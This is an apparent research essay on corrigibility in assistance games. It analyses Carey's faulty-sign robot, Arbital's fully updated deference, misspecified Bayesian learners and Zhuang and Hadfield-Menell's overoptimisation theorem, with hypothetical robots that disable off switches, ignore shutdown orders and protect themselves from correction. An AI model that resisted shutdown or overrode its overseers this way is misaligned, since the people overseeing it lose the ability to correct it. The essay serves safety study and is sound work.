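Learning that θ is 1, its true value, would make Carey's robot more inclined to choose a, because its estimate of a would rise from 28 to 54. If the robot had the right rule for interpreting H, the order a′ would raise that estimate to about 53.7. The paperclip robot with the backwards scale had a similar problem. It interpreted H's choice correctly and then put what it had learned into the wrong formula.

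Milli and colleagues had already proved a general version of this. In their model, a robot that acts on an estimate of θ follows an order only if some θ in its set makes the ordered action the best one. In their example, three actions have features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the reward is a weighted sum of the features. The third action is best if the weights sum to a positive number, and the first is best if the sum is negative. The middle action is never the single best choice, so if H orders it, perhaps because of something the two features leave out, R will do something else. Milli and colleagues remark that a wrong set of θ could have disastrous effects for this reason.

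Gleave gives an everyday example in the comments under *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*. If an assistant is convinced that you love vanilla ice cream, asking it for chocolate won't change its mind. It might decide that you are biased against admitting to such a plain taste.

### Adding a shutdown button

In the second game, action a takes R to a button state. If R ignores the recommendation of a′, H can now respond by ordering R to shut down, which yields a reward of 0.

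The faulty robot interprets this order as it did the first. It expects a reward of 2 or 54 for carrying on and 0 for shutting down, so an H who knew θ would want it to carry on in either case. The button state has three actions, so the robot puts the probability of a mistaken shutdown order at ε/3, whether θ is 0 or 1. Its belief therefore stays at one half, and it carries on, so H loses 50.

The game is still worth −1.05 to H, so the button has added nothing. If the faulty robot had obeyed the order when θ was 1, the value in the last row of the table would have been 0 instead of −50, and the game would have been worth 1.45. Carey concludes that a robot with this fault lacks an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button, which is a central requirement of corrigibility. His later games give R a hard-coded response to the button.

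In this game, H knows θ, gives the right order twice, and would have been right to insist. R overrules H anyway because its formula makes the right orders look like errors. In Milli and colleagues' analysis, by contrast, R gains by overruling an H who makes mistakes.

### A robot that is unsure of everything except the sign

Suppose the faulty robot, R, plays the off-switch game, where Δ is its incentive to defer to H. R believes its action is worth 2 or 54 with equal probability, so acting without asking is worth 28. If H never makes mistakes, R expects H to approve every time. Deferring is then also worth 28, and Δ is 0. If R thinks H wrongly switches it off 0.5% of the time, deferring is worth 0.995 × 28 = 27.86, and Δ is −0.14. R then prefers to disable the switch.

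With the correct formula, R would believe the action is worth 2 or −50. Acting without asking would be worth −24, so without H its best option would be to switch itself off, which is worth 0. Deferring to a perfect H would be worth half of 2, or 1, so Δ would be 1. Even if H gave the wrong answer 0.5% of the time, Δ would still be about 0.87.

The faulty robot is uncertain in the ordinary sense, since its belief has a standard deviation of 26, which is large relative to its mean of 28. If R had a normally distributed belief with the same mean and standard deviation, it would defer to a rational H, with Δ at about 1.9. It would do so because about 14% of that distribution lies below zero, so R would allow for the action being harmful. The faulty robot's belief includes only two values, both positive, so nothing H could reveal about θ would make stopping worthwhile.

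Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state this condition: Δ is sure to be positive only if R thinks the action could be either good or bad. But their general advice, that more uncertainty means a stronger incentive to preserve the off switch, is easy to read as a claim about the amount of uncertainty. If we replaced 54 with 540 or 5,400 in Carey's game, R would be far less certain what the action is worth, but Δ would still be 0 with a perfect H. With an H who sometimes makes mistakes, Δ would become more negative, because R would think it had more to lose from a mistaken shutdown.

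### The assumption that fails

Carey's game is consistent with the earlier theorems, which assume that R's beliefs are correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that R's initial belief about U matches the distribution from which the game draws U. Milli and colleagues prove that R never expects to lose by departing from an order, provided R has the correct posterior over θ. Carey identifies the second assumption as the one that fails. R has the wrong formula, so its posterior is wrong and its departures from H's orders can reduce the reward.

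This describes the failure correctly but doesn't quite identify its cause. R's prior over θ is correct in Carey's game, and as we saw, a faulty robot with the correct posterior over θ would do just as badly, because it would value the action at 54. The theorems require R to have a correct belief about the *reward*, and a correct belief about θ provides this only when combined with the right formula.

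Later papers often describe the problem as a wrong prior, which can also be misleading. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, write that a CIRL robot may ignore instructions if it has an inaccurate prior, which makes instructions less useful for correcting important errors. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Carey for the same point and extends it to wrong priors about how rational the human is. These descriptions fit if "prior" means R's belief about the whole reward function, since the faulty robot gives no weight to the true value of −50. A prior that gives the truth too little weight, but not zero, is much easier to correct, as the paperclip example showed. In Carey's game, with the right formula and ε at 0.01, a single recommendation of a′ makes R obey if its prior gave θ = 1 a probability of at least about 1 in 10,000.

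Carey and Everitt do give an example in which a prior over two models of the human causes the problem. An AI can manipulate an operator before asking which of three things the operator wants. In one model, manipulation shifts the operator's answer by one place, and in the other it has no effect. A CIRL robot will manipulate the operator and then interpret the answer using whichever model its prior makes more likely. It earns more than 2/3 if that model is right and −2/3 if it is wrong, while shutting down would earn 0. A robot that left the operator alone and followed the answer would earn 2/3 in both cases. Here, too, the CIRL robot expects to do better than an obedient robot and may do worse than one that is switched off.

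### How far the example reaches

Carey stipulates the wrong sign, the loss of 50 and the 10% fault rate. The game therefore proves that a robot designed to learn what H wants *can* ignore a shutdown order and cause H a large loss. It gives no evidence of how often designers would make such an error, or how much damage it would usually cause.

The loss doesn't need to be as large as 50, though. With a loss of L, the game breaks even at a fault rate of 3/(1 + L). At Carey's rate of 10%, any loss above 29 makes the robot not worth using. If L is 1,000, a fault rate of 0.3% is enough to do the same. The argument therefore doesn't need errors to be common if the possible losses are large, though whether they are large is a separate question.

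An error in size can have the same effect as an error in sign. Suppose the designers misplace the decimal point and write 2 − 0.52θ. R then believes that a pays 2 or 1.48, both more than 1, and ignores H just as before. The effect of an error depends on whether R still believes there is a situation in which H's order would be right. Many other errors do no harm. A robot using 2 − 5.2θ underestimates the coefficient by a factor of ten but still does what H wants, because it understands that H would prefer a′ when θ is 1. With ε at 0.01, any formula of the form 2 − cθ works in the first game as long as c is between about 1 and 200, although the true value is 52. (Above 200, R won't take a even when H recommends it, because of the 0.5% chance that H did so by mistake.)

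Carey's argument therefore applies only to robots whose reward model is wrong in a way that rules out every reason H could have for the order. Many other robots with wrong reward models will still accept correction.

Rohin Shah, who discussed Carey's paper in a 2019 issue of his *Alignment Newsletter*, argues that really bad outcomes arise only if R becomes confident in the wrong reward because of some misspecification. R could also resist the off switch while unsure of the reward, by disabling the switch and then only watching H until it has learned how to be useful. Shah thinks this isn't ideal but is hardly a catastrophe.

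### Why Carey expects errors

Carey takes the example seriously mainly because a shutdown button is meant for cases where every other safeguard has failed, including the work that went into the reward formula. A switch that works only when the formula is right is therefore least reliable in the cases where H most needs it. If designers could be sure that the formula and the prior had no errors, the off-switch theorem would apply, but they would also have much less use for a switch.

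Carey also thinks that errors are likely. Exact Bayesian reasoning is infeasible, so designers will rely on many heuristics and approximations. To be safe, these would have to be free of bugs and misunderstandings, and they would have to let R learn every parameter that could matter in any future situation where its values might diverge from H's. These are demanding requirements for a first version, though Carey doesn't estimate how likely it is to meet them.

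Gleave replies that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, although some methods are more fragile than others. He adds that, to the best of his knowledge, CIRL's creators never believed it would solve corrigibility under Carey's assumptions. This seems fair to them, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that an overconfident robot would be hard to correct. But Gleave's reply doesn't address how the bug in Carey's game affects the off switch. Like a bug in most parts of a machine, it is a reason to turn the robot off, but it also removes the robot's reason to let anyone do so.

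The disagreement is partly about how R should treat a shutdown order. In CIRL, R treats the order as evidence and then decides what to do. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over this discretion, which Milli and colleagues defend and Carey criticises. The discretion is useful when R knows enough to recognise a bad order, but it lets R disregard a good one when R is wrong about which orders are bad.

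### Whether a broader prior would have left room for doubt

Russell gives a more direct reply in *Human Compatible*. As Shah summarises it, a robot should never assign zero probability to any hypothesis about what people want. It could start with simple hypotheses and add more complicated ones as the simple ones become worse at explaining the evidence.

This works very well in Carey's game. Suppose each robot knows, as the designers do, that one robot in ten has the wrong sign in its formula. When H recommends a′, the faulty robot can now explain the order by supposing that its own sign is wrong and θ is 1. The order raises the probability it gives this explanation from 5% to about 91%, because H would recommend a′ on purpose only in this case, so the robot takes a′. The correct robots also keep following H's orders, and the average reward rises from −1.05 to 1.5. R doesn't need to have the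 fault rate right. With ε at 0.01, a prior probability of about 0.5% that its sign is wrong is enough.

Designers don't have to foresee the exact error either, because R needs only one hypothesis under which H's order makes sense. Milli and colleagues found evidence for this in simulations that varied how many features of an action R considered. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than one with the correct set, and it still earned more than a robot that always obeyed. A robot with missing features was less obedient than it should have been. They recommend erring toward a more complex model for R.

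Shah agrees with Carey that a robot with wrong beliefs about the reward would quite likely disobey shutdown commands. He finds the criticism worrying if designers can't put even a reasonable prior over reward functions, but he thinks that is quite a strong claim. He thinks an expanding prior could work in principle, but says that it may not be computationally feasible and that it isn't clear how it would deal with human preferences that change over time. Benavoli and colleagues leave open whether designers could use what they know about human preferences to build priors that favour deferring.

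Designers also have to get more than the prior right. *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, a review of Russell's book, objects that his approach needs many components to be "right enough". For instance, R needs a good model of human mistakes, and it has to identify which part of its world model represents the human whose preferences it should learn. The review argues instead for an agent that predicts how highly a person would rate each action after long consideration, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It suggests that errors in these predictions would do less harm, though it offers this only as an intuition.

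With a broader prior, R can also take the right action for the wrong reason. Suppose θ is 0, but action a carries some hazard that is missing from the formula 2 − 52θ, and H recommends a′ because of the hazard. R will conclude that θ is 1 and take a′, as H wants, but it will also use this false belief about θ in later decisions.

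## The case that learning from evidence does not cure a wrong model

In a CIRL game, R keeps learning for as long as H keeps acting. When H objects, R updates its beliefs, and it eventually corrects the errors that its model allows it to correct. With other errors, learning can make things worse, because the error remains while R loses the uncertainty that gave it a reason to listen to H.

### Fully updated deference

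The argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, and Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets it out. R defers because H knows something about the reward that R doesn't. But R can find out what H knows by observing H. Once R has learned all it can, it has "fully updated" and has no reason to defer. H may not mind if R's way of learning leads to H's true reward. Otherwise, R pursues the wrong reward, and nothing H does will change R's estimate.

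In CIRL, R has an incentive to resolve its uncertainty because information helps it earn more reward, and deferring to H is one way to do so. *The Oversight Game* (2025), a paper on when an AI agent should be under human oversight, wrongly describes CIRL as giving R an incentive to remain uncertain.

As in CIRL's deployment phase, uncertainty affects what R does only while R still expects to learn. The post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* measures this expected learning by how much R expects its belief to change, and adds that the expected gain falls to zero fairly quickly as an agent operates.

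### Arbital's three candidates

An Arbital example has three candidate reward functions, r₁, r₂ and r₃, each with a probability of 1/3. No outcome is close to the best for all three. R believes that people know which candidate is right and would achieve fairly good results by that function if left alone. R comes to favour r₁ and starts acting on it, then sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button. It takes this as evidence against r₁, which leaves r₂ and r₃ with a probability of 1/2 each.

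R now has five options. It can carry on with r₁, switch to r₂, switch to r₃, maximise the average of r₂ and r₃, or shut down and leave people to pursue whatever they want.

Arbital states the condition for shutting down without numbers, so here are some. Say that R scores 100 by pursuing the right reward and 0 by pursuing a wrong one, that any compromise between r₂ and r₃ scores 40 under both, and that people would score 60 without R. Carrying on is then worth 0, switching to either candidate is worth 50, and the compromise is worth 40. Shutting down is worth 60, so R shuts down, even though it is far better than people at pursuing any given reward. With ten candidates left instead of two, a guess would be worth only 10, and the case for shutting down would be stronger still. (It fails if a good compromise exists. If the candidates are paperclips and staples, a world with half of each may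 well beat anything people would do.)

But R also has a sixth option. It can avoid the shutdown, find out which candidate is right, and then act. This is worth 100 if R can find out for certain, and it beats shutting down even if R ends up only 61% sure of its answer. Adding more candidates doesn't change this, because it lowers the value of guessing but not the value of finding out first.

If r₂ is H's true reward, R's resistance leaves H with 100 instead of 60. The danger is that H's true reward may not be on the list. R will still settle on one of the three candidates and expect to score 100, while H gets whatever that candidate happens to deliver. Arbital uses T for the target that R reaches after all its learning, and argues that a sufficiently intelligent robot heading for T will accept or resist correction as if someone had programmed it with T from the start. This applies even before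 R has finished learning, because R can foresee that it will later want to act without interference, which gives it a reason to protect itself now. R also has a reason to stop its programmers from repairing the way it learns, because the repaired version would lead to a different target.

Arbital argues that if designers made R believe it will never find out which candidate reward is right, they would undermine its reason for deferring. R defers only if it thinks people act in a way that suits the true reward, and if they do, watching them reveals what that reward is. If people behaved the same way whichever candidate was true, their behaviour would have to be reasonably good under all of them, and R could probably do the same thing better. If R's uncertainty had nothing to do with people's behaviour, R would have no reason to defer to them.

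R would allow itself to be shut down only if it concluded from the attempt that its beliefs would still be wrong *after* it had updated on that attempt. Arbital offers no way to build such a robot, because R would ordinarily treat the attempt as one more piece of evidence, update on it, and trust the result.

### Learning without leaving H in charge

The off-switch game does not include the sixth option. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, R can learn about the reward in this game only by letting H decide. In the hotel example, with the range −40 to 60, asking H was worth 18 and booking without asking was worth 10. Suppose R can also learn exactly what the booking is worth to H by reading H's old messages. R can then make the good bookings and skip the bad ones without asking, which is also worth 18. The value of R's best option without H rises from 10 to 18, so Δ falls from 8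 to 0.

If H gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, asking is worth 16.7 and Δ is −1.3. R will read the messages without asking H, unless reading them reduces the payoff by more than 1.3. *The Veto Variable* also notes that the incentive can change sign once R has another source for the same information. R's calculation assumes that R interprets the messages correctly. If R misinterprets them, asking H could reveal the mistake, but R has no reason to ask.

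R may also keep learning from H while ignoring H's orders. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends the off-switch game to 100 rounds with two possible actions, a and b. Action a is worth −1 each time and b is worth 1, but R doesn't know this. In the first round R proposes a, and H tells it to shut down. R would obey if the game had only one round, but 99 rounds remain and b might be good. If R thinks b is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, staying on to ask about b is worth 49.5 on average, and shutting down is worth 0. R therefore accepts H's verdict on a but disobeys the order to shut down, doing nothing for the rest of the round and proposing b in the next.

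H could reject a only by ordering a shutdown, so R couldn't tell "not that" from "stop altogether". A simple fix in this case is to let H also answer "wait". A rational H will use that answer whenever some other action is worth proposing, and R then has no reason to ignore an order to shut down. But the fix relies on R interpreting H's answers correctly. A commenter under the post argues that R can cope even with an irrational H if it knows exactly how H is irrational, and that a fully updated robot runs into trouble when its human model or its prior is wrong. The same commenter says CIRL offers only "object-level corrigibility", in which H can correct R's beliefs about the reward but not the assumptions R uses to form them.

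### When every hypothesis is false

If none of a Bayesian learner's hypotheses is true, its posterior concentrates, as evidence accumulates, on the hypotheses closest to the process that produces the data. Berk studied this behavior in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966).

"Closest" has an exact meaning here. Take a choice between two options. If H really picks the first with probability p, and a hypothesis predicts that H will pick it with probability q, the distance between them is

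D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the prediction is exactly right and grows as the prediction gets worse. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* extends the result to much larger models, showing that the posterior gathers around the hypotheses in the prior that minimise this divergence. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior collapses onto a single point, without assuming that the model is true, so a learner can become certain of something false.

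*Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) gives a small example in which someone estimates the variance of some measurements while wrongly assuming that their average is 0. The estimate converges on the true variance plus the square of the true average. If the true variance is 1 and the true average is 3, the estimate converges on 10, so taking more measurements does not correct the error.

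Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the influence of the prior fades as the data grow, but collecting more data generally doesn't reduce the effect of a wrong model. With the paperclip robots, too, evidence soon corrected a lopsided prior but not a missing term.

For R, the distance D measures how well a hypothesis predicts what H does, not how good the results are for H if R acts on that hypothesis. A hypothesis can predict H's behavior very well and still lead to very bad results for H.

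### The slow route

Suppose H drives to work by a fast road or a slow one, and takes the slow road 70% of the time because it is safer. R's model has no term for safety. It contains only two hypotheses, that H dislikes speed or that H likes it. The slow road is worth 1 more than the fast one under the first hypothesis and 1 less under the second. R assumes that H is noisily rational with β = 1, so by the formula from the off-switch game, H should take the slow road 73% of the time if H dislikes speed and 27% if H likes it.

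Each time H takes the slow road, the odds in favour of "dislikes speed" go up by a factor of 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. Each time H takes the fast road, they go down by the same factor. If R starts with even odds, typical behaviour produces these beliefs:

| Choices | Slow | Fast | Odds that H dislikes speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 55 to 1 |
| 20 | 14 | 6 | 3,000 to 1 |

The distance D from H's actual behaviour is 0.002 for "dislikes speed" and 0.40 for "likes speed". With each choice H makes, the log odds of "dislikes speed" over "likes speed" grow on average by the difference, about 0.4, so the odds grow exponentially for as long as H keeps driving.

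On the usual roads, R's mistake is harmless, and its prediction of 73% is very close to the truth. Now suppose R is driving, and the only open road is a slow one over an icy mountain pass. R can take the road, ask H, or stay at home, which is worth 0. R thinks the trip is worth 1 if H dislikes speed and −1 if H likes speed. The trip is actually worth less than 0 to H because it is dangerous.

Before R had seen H drive, it would have asked, because asking was worth 0.23 on average and going without asking was worth 0 (Δ = 0.23). After ten typical choices, R values going at 0.96 and asking at 0.71 (Δ = −0.25), so it sets off over the pass without asking. Δ turns negative as soon as R has seen two more slow trips than fast ones. If R assumed that H answers its questions without error, Δ would stay positive, but it would be only 0.018 after ten choices and 0.0003 after twenty, so even a tiny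 penalty for asking would outweigh it.

If H does manage to refuse, R learns something from it, whereas Carey's faulty robot learned nothing from H's order. After twenty choices, one refusal lowers the odds from about 3,000 to 1 to about 1,100 to 1, and H would have to refuse eight times in a row to bring them back to even. R has only two hypotheses, neither of which includes safety, so if H kept refusing after that, R would become convinced that H likes speed and start taking fast, dangerous roads.

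The odds can become extreme even if H's choices favour neither hypothesis. Suppose H takes each road half the time. Both hypotheses are then equally far from the truth, and Berk showed that in such cases the posterior need not converge. More than a third of the time, 100 choices will split at least as unevenly as 55 to 45, and a 55 to 45 split gives odds of about 22,000 to 1. In roughly three cases out of four, R will favour one hypothesis by more than 50 to 1 after 100 choices, and later choices may lead it to favour the other just as strongly.

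*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives a similar example in which the learner thinks a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time. If the true figure is 60%, the posterior converges to 80%, exponentially fast once there is enough data. Letting the learner consider every value between 20% and 80% fixes this, but the paper finds the same problem in regression with many variables, even when the hypotheses have no such gaps.

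Some remedies make the learner less confident. Jewson reviews a family of them that raise the probability of the data to a power w, usually below 1, before updating. With w = 1/2, R would need twenty typical choices instead of ten to reach odds of 55 to 1. R would stay willing to ask for longer, which would give H more time, but it would still be moving towards the same false conclusion.

The calculations also assume that H keeps making choices whatever R does. But a robot that acts on its beliefs affects what it sees next. If R starts doing all the driving, H no longer chooses between roads and R's belief stops changing. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study learners who act as well as observe, and note that their behaviour does not always converge.

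### Whether R is right to resist

Defenders of reward uncertainty can reply that Arbital's example proves less than it seems to. If H's true reward is one of the three candidates, R resists shutdown only because it expects to do better by that reward than people would. H then gains from R staying on unless R has made a mistake about the facts, and more capable systems should make fewer such mistakes. On this view, fully updated deference combines a wrong prior with the practical difficulty of keeping a system's beliefs accurate when developers mostly select for systems that get things done, and is not a separate problem.

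This seems right about Arbital's example, but more capability removes only the mistakes that R can recognise. The slow-route robot makes no arithmetic errors, so a more capable robot with the same two hypotheses would reach the same odds.

A commenter under *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* doesn't find fully updated deference very compelling either. The commenter writes that if the other problems with reward uncertainty went away, a robot that maximised expected reward would be "aligned but not corrigible", which would be fine even though it would stop us from shutting it down.

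This reply is weak because many researchers want corrigibility in case value learning goes wrong. They doubt that anyone can write down a procedure that reaches the right answer with unlimited data, and they hope they won't need one if the robot accepts correction. If reward uncertainty keeps R safe in the long run only when R learns the right reward, they still need such a procedure.

It could still be useful before that point. A robot with much left to learn has reasons to ask, and researchers might improve its human model and prior while it is still unsure. Whether this works depends on whether people find the errors before the robot becomes confident. The slow-route robot needed very little evidence to become confident, but it had only two hypotheses to choose between. A robot with many hypotheses would probably take much longer.

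### The dispute between Russell and Yudkowsky

Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) relays an exchange on this between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, founder of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. It illustrates MIRI's side with a robot that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Its makers point out that it doesn't know the colour, so it should let them switch it off and pursue their own values, which will probably involve a lot of that colour. The robot asks them for the colour. They say red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips.

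Russell objects that the robot is certain of a very bad reward. This could happen only if someone gave it a prior in which people want paperclips in one of three colours and every other possibility has zero probability. A robot with a weak prior would converge gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission in the meantime.

The slow-route example supports Russell's point. Suppose R has a third hypothesis, that H wants safety, which also predicts the slow road 73% of the time, and that R starts with equal odds on all three. After twenty typical choices, R has almost ruled out "likes speed" but considers the other two equally likely, because they predict the same choices. The icy pass is worth 1 under one of them and −1 under the other, so Δ returns to 0.23 and R asks.

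Yudkowsky answers that R can stop deferring without being certain, once it no longer expects further observation to be worthwhile. It then acts on the average of the possibilities that remain. R can foresee this and will defend itself in the meantime. Russell replies that the plan MIRI describes amounts to "do nothing, keep observing". If that is guaranteed to be harmless, he sees no problem with it, and if it isn't, R should ask first, as in the off-switch game. His reply holds for a single decision with a rational H. But in the 100-round game, R kept observing after H had told it to shut down, and whether that was harmless depended on what R did next.

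Yudkowsky and Russell agree on several points, despite the tone of their exchange. Yudkowsky accepts that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, so looking for such a rule is progress. He also accepts that a perfect rule would produce a robot that does what people want. Russell accepts that a robot with a fixed, "known" reward won't want H to switch it off. Alexander concludes that their main disagreement seems to be whether R could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Russell's argument works if this can't happen; otherwise, Yudkowsky's does. In CIRL terms, they disagree about whether designers can write both a prior that includes H's true reward, or something close enough to it, and a human model that lets R find it.

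Yudkowsky thinks that any rule people currently know how to state would lead R to an average far from human values, and that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. Russell thinks a near miss would be good enough. If the prior excludes the true reward but includes one that gives H at least 99.9% of the possible reward, H is probably still much better off than without R. Yudkowsky also argues that even if a good enough rule worked, R wouldn't let anyone edit it afterwards.

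## When a wrong reward causes partial loss and when it causes catastrophe

Russell's reply to Yudkowsky assumed that a nearly correct reward would be good enough, and the examples so far don't show whether it would be. The robot with the backwards scale still made 90 paperclips that H could use, and Carey stipulated the loss of 50 in his game. A loss is catastrophic here if nobody can undo it and it is either unlimited or very large compared with anything H could gain. Whether a wrong reward leads to such a loss depends on what the reward leaves out, how hard R optimises, whether the things H values compete for the same resources, whether R's actions are reversible, and whether H can still correct R.

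### Measuring a loss

Researchers often judge a robot by its regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward H gets. Regret doesn't distinguish disappointing robots from dangerous ones. The backwards paperclip robot has a regret of 60, but H still does better with it than with a robot that makes nothing. Carey's faulty robot, however, leaves H worse off than if it had stayed off.

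*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) therefore uses two other reference points. The baseline value is what H gets if nobody deploys the robot. The orthogonal value is what H would get from a very simple course of events unrelated to H's preferences, such as the world jumping at random between all its possible states. The orthogonal value is usually far below the baseline, because people have arranged the world to suit their preferences and have also evolved to fit it.

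A robot that knocks over a vase leaves H slightly below the baseline, while a catastrophic robot moves H much of the way from the baseline to the orthogonal value because it undoes much of what people had. If the baseline is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0, a robot that leaves H with 95 has undone 5% of the benefit, and one that leaves H with 10 has undone 90%.

Marklund and colleagues do not measure against the worst possible outcome, which Fluri and colleagues (2025) and others use, because only a malicious robot would aim for it. People who clear a rainforest, for example, harm the animals without meaning to, and would harm them more if they tried. Marklund and colleagues' measure accounts for permanence only indirectly, by adding up rewards over time, so damage that H can repair counts only until H repairs it.

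### A budget for two goods

Suppose H values two things, x and y, that share a budget of x + y = 10. R's formula contains x but not y. H's actions may teach R how much H values x, but R will move the budget from y to x whatever it learns. How much this hurts depends on H's true utility, V. The table shows three possibilities:

| State (x, y) | R's reward | V = x + y | V = √x + √y | V = ln x + ln y |
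|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 9) | 1 | 10 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | 10 | 4.47 | 3.22 |
| (9, 1) | 9 | 10 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| (9.9, 0.1) | 9.9 | 10 | 3.46 | −0.01 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 10 | 3.16 | −∞ |

If V is x + y, x is a perfect substitute for y, so R's mistake does no harm. If V is √x + √y, each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before, and moving from (5, 5) to (10, 0) lowers H's utility from 4.47 to 3.16, a real but limited loss. If V is ln x + ln y, H can't do without y. H's utility falls by about 2.3 each time y shrinks to a tenth of its size, so the loss grows without limit as y approaches zero.

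The starting point matters too. From (1, 9), R at first raises H's utility, under both the square-root and the logarithmic versions, because H has too little x. H's utility peaks at (5, 5), returns to its starting value at (9, 1), and then falls below it. Designers who tested R only between (1, 9) and (5, 5) would see R's reward and H's utility rise together, and would have no reason to suspect that the reward formula was wrong.

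### The overoptimisation theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this result. Their model makes the following assumptions:

- The world has L attributes that H cares about. H's utility V is continuous and rises with every one of them.
- A state s is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that also rises with every attribute. More of one thing therefore eventually means less of another.
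- Each attribute has a lower bound.
- R's proxy reward depends on fewer than L attributes, and it is continuous and rises with each attribute it includes.
- R changes the world gradually, through feasible states, and optimises completely. It takes the proxy reward as high as it can go, or raises it forever if there is no maximum.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lower bound. If one were still above its bound, R could reduce it slightly to increase an attribute the proxy includes.

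The main theorem describes when this leaves H badly off. It depends on the set of feasible states worth at least u to H, where u is any level of utility. If this set is compact for every u, which roughly means that it doesn't stretch off to infinity in any direction, then for any u and any proxy that omits an attribute, optimising the proxy eventually takes H's utility to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the set isn't compact for some u, there is an incomplete proxy that R could optimise completely while H's utility keeps returning to at least u.

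The budget example with square roots illustrates the proof. If u is 4, the states worth at least 4 to H have x between 1 and 9. Because R optimises completely, it will push x above 9 by taking more from y. From then on, every state R visits scores higher on the proxy than any state worth at least 4 to H, so each is worth less than 4 to H.

The three utility functions meet different conditions. With V = x + y, every split of the budget is worth 10, even one with a very large x and a very negative y, so the set isn't compact. With square roots the set is compact, but y can't go below 0, where H's utility is still 3.16. With logarithms, H's utility falls below any level as y approaches 0.

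How far an omitted attribute can fall therefore matters as much as the error. Suppose y can go below zero, as savings can turn into debt, and let V = −e^(−x) − e^(−y). On the same budget, H's utility is about −0.01 at (5, 5), −1 at (10, 0), −148 at (15, −5) and −22,000 at (20, −10). The same robot with the same formula lowers H's utility by about 1 if y can't fall below 0, and by about 22,000 if the limit is −10.

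Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give three conditions that together guarantee the set is compact. First, H's utility and the constraint must each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute. Second, each attribute must always use up at least some minimum amount of the shared resource. Third, an attribute's *sensitivity*, which is what H gains from one more unit of the resource spent on it, must never rise as H gets more of the attribute, and must shrink towards zero. The third condition is the usual assumption of diminishing returns.

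"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content online. H's utility is the sum of four attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of these attributes can add up to at most 100. The designers include only the first two in the proxy because they are easier to measure. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), where H's utility is 16. As the system shifts resources to the first two attributes, H's utility rises to 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5), then falls to 14.1 when the other two reach zero. H ends up worse off than at the start, but the loss is not catastrophic if those two attributes cannot fall below zero.

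### How realistic the assumptions are

NeurIPS published the referees' reports on *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). One referee thought the results depended heavily on the assumption that everything rises with every attribute, and called it "an incredibly strong assumption" that utility splits into separate terms. (The main theorem doesn't need utility to split this way; only the list of sufficient conditions does.) Another rejected the setup because it assumes an AI that can do anything, whereas engineers build systems for particular tasks and test their objectives.

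Two of the assumptions seem safe, namely that any formula people write will omit something and that most of what people value competes for money, time, energy or attention. The assumption that the robot optimises completely is much less certain, since a real robot may run out of ways to raise its reward long before y is gone.

The lower bounds are also hard to judge. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the theorem and suggests that these bounds come from outside the system, for example from regulation or from users changing their behaviour. People who leave a harmful website limit the harm it can do them. Such limits protect H only while R can't get around them, so the second referee's objection is weaker the more capable and general R is.

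### Keeping the rest of the world as it was

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first, which Hadfield-Menell calls conservative optimisation, requires R to keep every attribute omitted from the proxy at its starting value. If the proxy also assigns the included attributes the same utility H would, given those starting values, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain for H.

In the budget example this protects H completely but makes R useless, because x has to stay at 1 when y is held at 9. R can help only if the budget has some slack or if its formula contains at least two things it can trade against each other.

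One of the referees pointed out that keeping things constant can be harmful. If a tree is growing nearby and its height isn't in the proxy, R will have to keep cutting it back. R would also need to know which attributes to keep constant, and those are the ones missing from the proxy. In practice, designers would have to penalise change in general, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do robustly.

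A weaker version of the idea is to optimise less hard. Hadfield-Menell draws on economists' studies of this in people. For example, paying teachers a fixed salary may be better than paying them by test scores, because strongly rewarding the measurable part of their work takes effort away from the rest.

### Updating the reward along the way

The second remedy is for H to step in at regular intervals and either give R a new proxy or switch it off. This alone guarantees nothing, because a robot could destroy a huge amount of y for a tiny gain in x before H has time to react. The only plan that is safe against every possible robot is to switch it off at once, which gains nothing.

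Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that R is efficient, meaning that it takes resources from y only to use them for x. They prove that if H builds the proxy from the attributes with the highest current sensitivity, every gain in the proxy close enough to the current state is a gain for H. As long as R changes things slowly compared with how often H steps in, H can keep improving the world by repeatedly choosing a new proxy this way, until the most sensitive attributes are all equally sensitive.

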